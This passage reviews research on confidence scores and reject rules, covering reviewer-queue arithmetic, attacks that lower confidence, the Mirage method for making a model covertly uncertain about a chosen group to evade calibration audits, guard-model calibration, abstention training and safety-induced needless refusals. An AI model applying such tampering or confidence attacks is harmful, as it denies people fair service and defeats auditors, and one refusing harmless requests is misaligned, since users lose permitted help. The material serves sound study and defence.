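Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and defers 5% of them, or 500, to ten reviewers. At eight minutes per case, each reviewer can handle 60 cases in an eight-hour day, so together they can handle 600. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of the number deferred each day is about 22, so chance alone would almost never produce more than 600.

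A robust model with lower scores might defer 12% of the cases at the same threshold. The reviewers would then receive 1,200 cases and fall behind by 600 each day. After five days, 3,000 cases would be waiting, and a new case would wait five days for review.

An attacker can lengthen the queue by lowering the scores of correct answers. If 800 more cases a day fall below the threshold, the reviewers receive 2,000 and fall behind by 1,400 each day. Even with the original model, just over 100 extra deferrals a day, or about 1% of all cases, would start a queue.

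The table adds invented counts of mistakes. The model gets 400 cases wrong every day, and it answers all 800 attacked cases correctly but gives them the lowest confidence scores.

| Situation | Cases for reviewers | Growth of queue per day | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 500 | 0 | 150 | 1.6% |
| Robust model, old threshold | 1,200 | 600 | 90 | 1.0% |
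| Robust model, new threshold | 500 | 0 | 150 | 1.6% |
| Robust model under attack, old threshold | 2,000 | 1,400 | 90 | 1.1% |
| Robust model under attack, threshold lowered to fit capacity | 600 | 0 | 400 | 4.3% |

The reviewers could finish 1,200 cases in a day, and avoid a queue, by spending four minutes on each instead of eight. With the original model, the whole system makes 160 mistakes a day, 150 in accepted answers and 10 by reviewers. If working faster raised the reviewers' error rate from 2% to 10%, the system would make 210 mistakes a day with the robust model and the old threshold, 90 in accepted answers and 120 by reviewers. Selective risk would still fall from 1.6% to 1.0%, because it includes only the mistakes in accepted answers.

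Loosening the threshold is the right response to a growing queue if the new model has simply lowered every score, as in the third row. It can also make sense when reviewers are rushed, because the loss from deferring a case includes the chance that the reviewer gets it wrong. Under attack, however, loosening the threshold can do serious harm. In the last row, the attacked cases fill all 600 places, so the reviewers see none of the model's 400 mistakes.

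The team can check whether the model or the inputs changed by running stored, trusted examples through the system. If the system defers 12% of these examples too, the model's scores have changed, but if it still defers 5%, the incoming cases have changed.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023), who showed that outsiders can tamper with training data so that many inputs trigger a fallback. If people handle the fallback, costs rise. There is little direct evidence on how such attacks affect human reviewers.

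### When the operator wants certain people rejected

The operator can also cause rejections by making its model uncertain about a chosen group. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The reject rule sends them into a long review that many will abandon, and regulators see few refusals.

Their training method, called Mirage, uses the ordinary loss for everyone outside the chosen group. For members of the group, it teaches the model these probabilities, with C for the number of classes:

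correct class: ε + (1 − ε)/C

every other class: (1 − ε)/C

With two classes and ε = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. The predicted label stays correct, but a threshold of 0.8 rejects the case. The table shows the results for four models, including expected calibration error (ECE) over all inputs.

| Data and chosen group | Group's share | Overall accuracy, before → after | Group accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after |
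|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: home-improvement applicants under 35 with low credit scores | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.009 → 0.029 |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.011 → 0.023 |
| Age from photographs: white men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.067 → 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100: willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 0.066 → 0.182 |

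Auditors can detect the change by checking calibration, because the model is right far more often on the chosen group than its confidence scores indicate. They would miss it if they checked only accuracy, even for that group separately.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit of calibration. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove a statement about its model without revealing the model:

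1. The operator commits to one model and proves that its scores on the auditor's test examples really come from that model.
2. The protocol sorts the predictions into groups by score and counts the correct ones, while keeping the individual results secret.
3. The operator proves that the gap between accuracy and average score is below a public limit in every group. The auditor learns only whether the model passes.

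Checking each score group matters because tampering with a small group can have little effect on the overall ECE. Willows make up 1% of the data, so changing only their scores could raise the ECE by at most 0.02. The reported rise was 0.116, which suggests that the training also changed other scores. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an operator can in principle alter the outputs in a chosen region and leave all others unchanged, which would make the overall ECE much less useful for detecting tampering.

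Even the check by score group can understate the problem. The credit model should give its chosen group scores near 0.6 while being right about 94% of the time, which is a gap of 0.34. The measured gap at that score was only 0.11, probably because ordinary uncertain predictions had similar scores and reduced it.

Adversarial training makes the audit harder to interpret. The robust CIFAR-10 models that Ledda and colleagues tested had an average signed ECE of 0.19, so a limit strict enough to catch the credit model would also fail a typical robust model that nobody had tampered with. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the operator has calibrated the model beforehand, and they treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not proof of misconduct. Comparing calibration across groups of people could help, because general under-confidence should appear in most groups, while tampering would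 stand out in one.

The auditor's examples must include enough members of the targeted group, or the audit can't detect the low scores. An operator who supplied the examples could leave the group out. Time and communication are also obstacles for large models. Checking 1,000 examples would take about seven minutes for the credit model, but nearly four days and more than a terabyte of communication for the network that estimates age.

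## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Some of the findings carry over, but researchers have yet to measure how adversarial training affects how a language model's confidence scores rank its mistakes. The closest study trained safety classifiers to give rewordings of a text the same score. This improved calibration in overconfident classifiers but worsened it in those that were already well calibrated. Training a model to abstain helped mainly by improving its answers.

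### What changes when the input is text

A limit such as 8 colour levels defines exactly which changes an attacker may make to an image. Text has no comparable limit, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers often ask another model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, but that model makes mistakes. Small shifts in meaning can also add up over several rewordings, so Tramèr's theorem, which requires a true distance, doesn't apply to sameness of meaning.

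Language models also have several kinds of confidence score. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 of them. Some use the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. Others measure how well several sampled answers agree, read the model's internal state, or ask the model how confident it is. Semantic entropy combines probabilities with sampling. It groups sampled answers by meaning and is high when the probability is spread over many groups.

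### Training guard models on rewordings

A guard model is a classifier that flags harmful text, usually by giving each response a probability of being safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found that one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41.

Their training method needs no safety labels. A language model rewrites each response in several ways and discards versions whose meaning has changed. The guard model scores the remaining versions, and training pulls all the scores towards one target:

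loss = average of |score of each version − target|

The target is usually a little below the median. It drops to the 25th percentile if a few versions score much higher than the rest, and rises to the 75th if a few score much lower. Targets based on the plain mean or median pushed scores up and lowered accuracy.

Pinneri and Louizos tested guard models from three families, each in two sizes. The table gives the ECE on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels. The last column shows the best temperature before and after training.

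| Guard model | Original | Original, temperature scaling | Trained | Trained, temperature scaling | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 | 5.0 → 2.8 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 | 5.0 → 3.2 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 1.1 → 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
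| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

The best temperature fell for the first four models, which means their confidence fell relative to their accuracy. This improved the calibration of LLaMA Guard, which had been overconfident, but worsened that of Granite Guardian, which had been well calibrated and became underconfident, like most robust CIFAR-10 models. The paper reports that training reduces ECE by up to 40%, but the largest reduction in the table is 35%.

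It also describes the trained models as calibrated about as well as, or better than, the originals with temperature scaling. But in the table, temperature scaling alone gives a lower ECE than training alone for all six models. Temperature scaling might have done even better with a wider search, which stopped at a temperature of 5.0, the value chosen for four of the original models. Combining the two methods gives the lowest ECE for every model except the smaller Granite Guardian. Unlike training on rewordings, though, temperature scaling needs labelled examples.

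This method raised accuracy by between one and two points on average, whereas adversarial training of image models lowers it. The models also became more consistent. For the larger LLaMA Guard, the average share of responses whose label flipped under at least one rewording fell from 45% to 25%. Results were mixed for styles not used in training, such as legal language or pirate talk. For three of the six models, rewordings flipped more of the confident "safe" labels after training than before.

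Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling reduces the rate of label flips among ShieldGemma's uncertain responses from 50% to 3%. They explain that scaling can't change any label at a threshold of 0.5. At a temperature of 5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69, which puts the response in the uncertain group. The rate therefore probably fell because the group gained many responses whose labels rarely flip.

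The method uses ordinary rewordings instead of searching for the most harmful one, so it is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Pinneri and Louizos leave adversarial attacks to future work and don't report how well the scores rank mistakes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found guard models overconfident in general and significantly miscalibrated in adversarial conditions.

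### Training a model to abstain

A language model can learn to say "I don't know" instead of relying on an external threshold. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked why this sometimes works better. They compared both approaches at the same coverage and split selective risk into parts:

r = e/c − a − b × (1 − c)/c

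Here e is the original model's error rate, c is coverage, and b is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. The answering gain, a, is the share of answered questions that training changes from wrong to right, minus the share it changes from right to wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. If it withholds 300 answers, including 240 of the wrong ones, 160 of the remaining 700 are wrong, a risk of 22.9%. If training also reduces the wrong answers among those 700 from 160 to 125, the risk falls to 17.9%, even though the model is no better at deciding when to abstain.

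Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They trained each model with TruthRL, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained were ones the original models got wrong. The figure was only 59.5% for abstentions based on a threshold on the original model's token probabilities, but 84.6% for those based on a threshold on semantic entropy.

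TruthRL still had the lower average risk, 26.9% compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy. Its answering gain was 5.1 points, more than the 4.4-point difference in risk. By the formula, its decisions about when to abstain must have been slightly worse on balance, adding about 0.7 points to its risk.

The researchers then trained the models only to answer correctly and afterwards added a threshold on a confidence score. The score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. This combination had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average risk over all 27 was 1.5 points lower. The advantage came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was better by 0.3 points on average.

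Accuracy training made every model more accurate, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it also made several of Llama's confidence scores much worse at ranking its mistakes, a side effect also seen in image models. AURC still improved in 28 of 36 cases because the models made fewer mistakes. The probe's ranking held up better, probably because the researchers refitted it after training.

### Attacks on stated confidence

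In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested whether an attacker can lower the confidence a model states in words. Their attacks make small changes to a question, such as swapping synonyms or adding typos, and keep the changes that lower the stated confidence. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical, general-knowledge and reasoning questions, and ran a smaller test on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

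Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. Attacks aimed at confidence lowered it more, by an average of 5.8 points with synonym swaps and 7.6 points with random word changes. These averages include many questions on which the attack failed. When an attack succeeded, confidence fell by about 18 points, enough to take a score from 90% to 72%, below a threshold of 80%. The two attacks tested on GPT-4o lowered confidence by an average of 4.8 and 6.6 points, so the larger model was not clearly safer.

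In another attack, a phrase added to the system prompt lowered confidence on later questions, by as much as 29.5 points in one setting. The average drop was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. The phrase also changed 56% of Llama's correct answers, but much of this effect is ordinary instability, since random words changed 45%.

Defences that reword or randomly alter the prompt mostly failed, and they changed the model's stated confidence even without an attack. One changed it on at least 71% of unattacked questions in every test on Llama-3-8B. None of the defences involved training the model.

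All these attacks lower confidence, so they mainly show how an attacker could cause needless rejections. Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks to have less room to raise confidence because it is usually high already. But a rise of a few points could still put a wrong answer above a threshold, and Obadinma and Zhu didn't measure how the attacks affect ranking.

### Changes in wording and context

When there is no attacker, the evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *Look It Up* (2025) used two similar wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 100 questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.84 to 0.88. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.13 between two different formats for stating confidence. Its tests included much smaller models,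 so the lower correlation may be due to the models as well as the change of format.

A language model's stated confidence can also depend on the surrounding text. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models stated higher confidence in the same reasoning, on average, when the problem came with extra context. Asking for confidence can also change the answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested how well models keep to an answer when someone tries to persuade them otherwise. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, they gave way more easily if they also had to state their confidence. By contrast, reading an image classifier's highest class probability doesn't change its prediction.

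However, a steady confidence score isn't necessarily useful. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence scores on 11 language models. Most scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded the instructions, but they also hardly changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. On one set of science questions, stated confidence scored 0.99 out of 1 for steadiness under rewording and 0.03 for sensitivity to a changed answer. Similarly, when Obadinma and Zhu deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence moved by less than 15%.

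Standard tests can fail to show that a confidence score ignores the model's answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depends only on the question's difficulty, and it had an ECE of almost zero and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score helps a reject rule avoid hard questions, but it would stay high if an attacker made the model answer an easy question wrongly.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar questions

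Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share was from the target, averaged over all targets. The table shows this average error for Llama-3-8B on trivia questions when the threshold was set on either other trivia questions or mathematics problems.

| Score | Set on trivia | Set on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.073 |
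| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.103 |
| Model's judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.035 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.280 |

An error of 0.255 means the share of wrong answers caught was about 25 percentage points off target on average. A larger number of mistakes can't explain this, though it could on corrupted images, so the wrong answers' scores must have shifted.

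Typing errors did little harm to the ranking. Instructing the model to be confident worsened the ranking for many scores, especially those based on token probabilities in GPT-4o-mini. Scores based on agreement between sampled answers were less affected.

A system can also keep adjusting its threshold while in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that learns only from user feedback, such as a thumbs up or down on each answer. The system can use one response to assess many thresholds, because it would have given the same answer at any threshold below that answer's score. An attacker may choose each question and its correct answer based on everything that has happened so far, but without knowing the system's current choice.

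The method limits the number of errors above the target to roughly the square root of the number of questions, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For a million questions, that is about 1,000 extra errors. If the system answered half of the questions with a target risk of 5%, those errors could raise the risk to only 5.2%. If it answered just 10,000, they could raise it to 15%. The guarantee is weak when the system answers a very small share of the questions, and it covers only the errors that users report.

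### Safety training and needless refusals

Language models also refuse requests that seem harmful. This resembles rejection, but it depends on whether the request is acceptable rather than whether the answer is likely to be right. Safety training can make models refuse harmless requests too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

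In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to refuse in response to harmless wording in those requests as well as to the harmful content. Accounting for this harmless wording during training improved the balance between resisting attacks and answering ordinary requests.

Language models may be able to be safe without needlessly refusing harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The models also differ in many ways besides safety training, so the comparison can't show how more safety training would affect any one model.

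*Command-V* (2025) comes closer to adversarial training. It trained a small add-on for a Llama model on 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts written to get past safety training. The share of harmful test prompts that succeeded fell from 31.3% to 12.2%. The experiment measured refusals, not the calibration of a confidence score.

### Which image findings have a counterpart in text

| Finding for image classifiers | Evidence from language models |
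|---|---|
| Robustness training lowers confidence | Found in four of six guard models, after training on rewordings |
| Better selective performance can come mainly from accuracy | Found for abstention training, but not tested for adversarial training |
| Attacks aimed at the score move it more than attacks aimed at the label | Found for stated confidence, but only for attacks that lower it |
| An attack can reverse the ranking without changing any answer | Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this by altering images, not text |
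| A threshold can fail on shifted inputs | Found for most of the 19 scores that Bakman and colleagues tested |
| Adversarial training makes the score harder to move | Not tested |
| A more robust model can rank its mistakes worse | Not tested |
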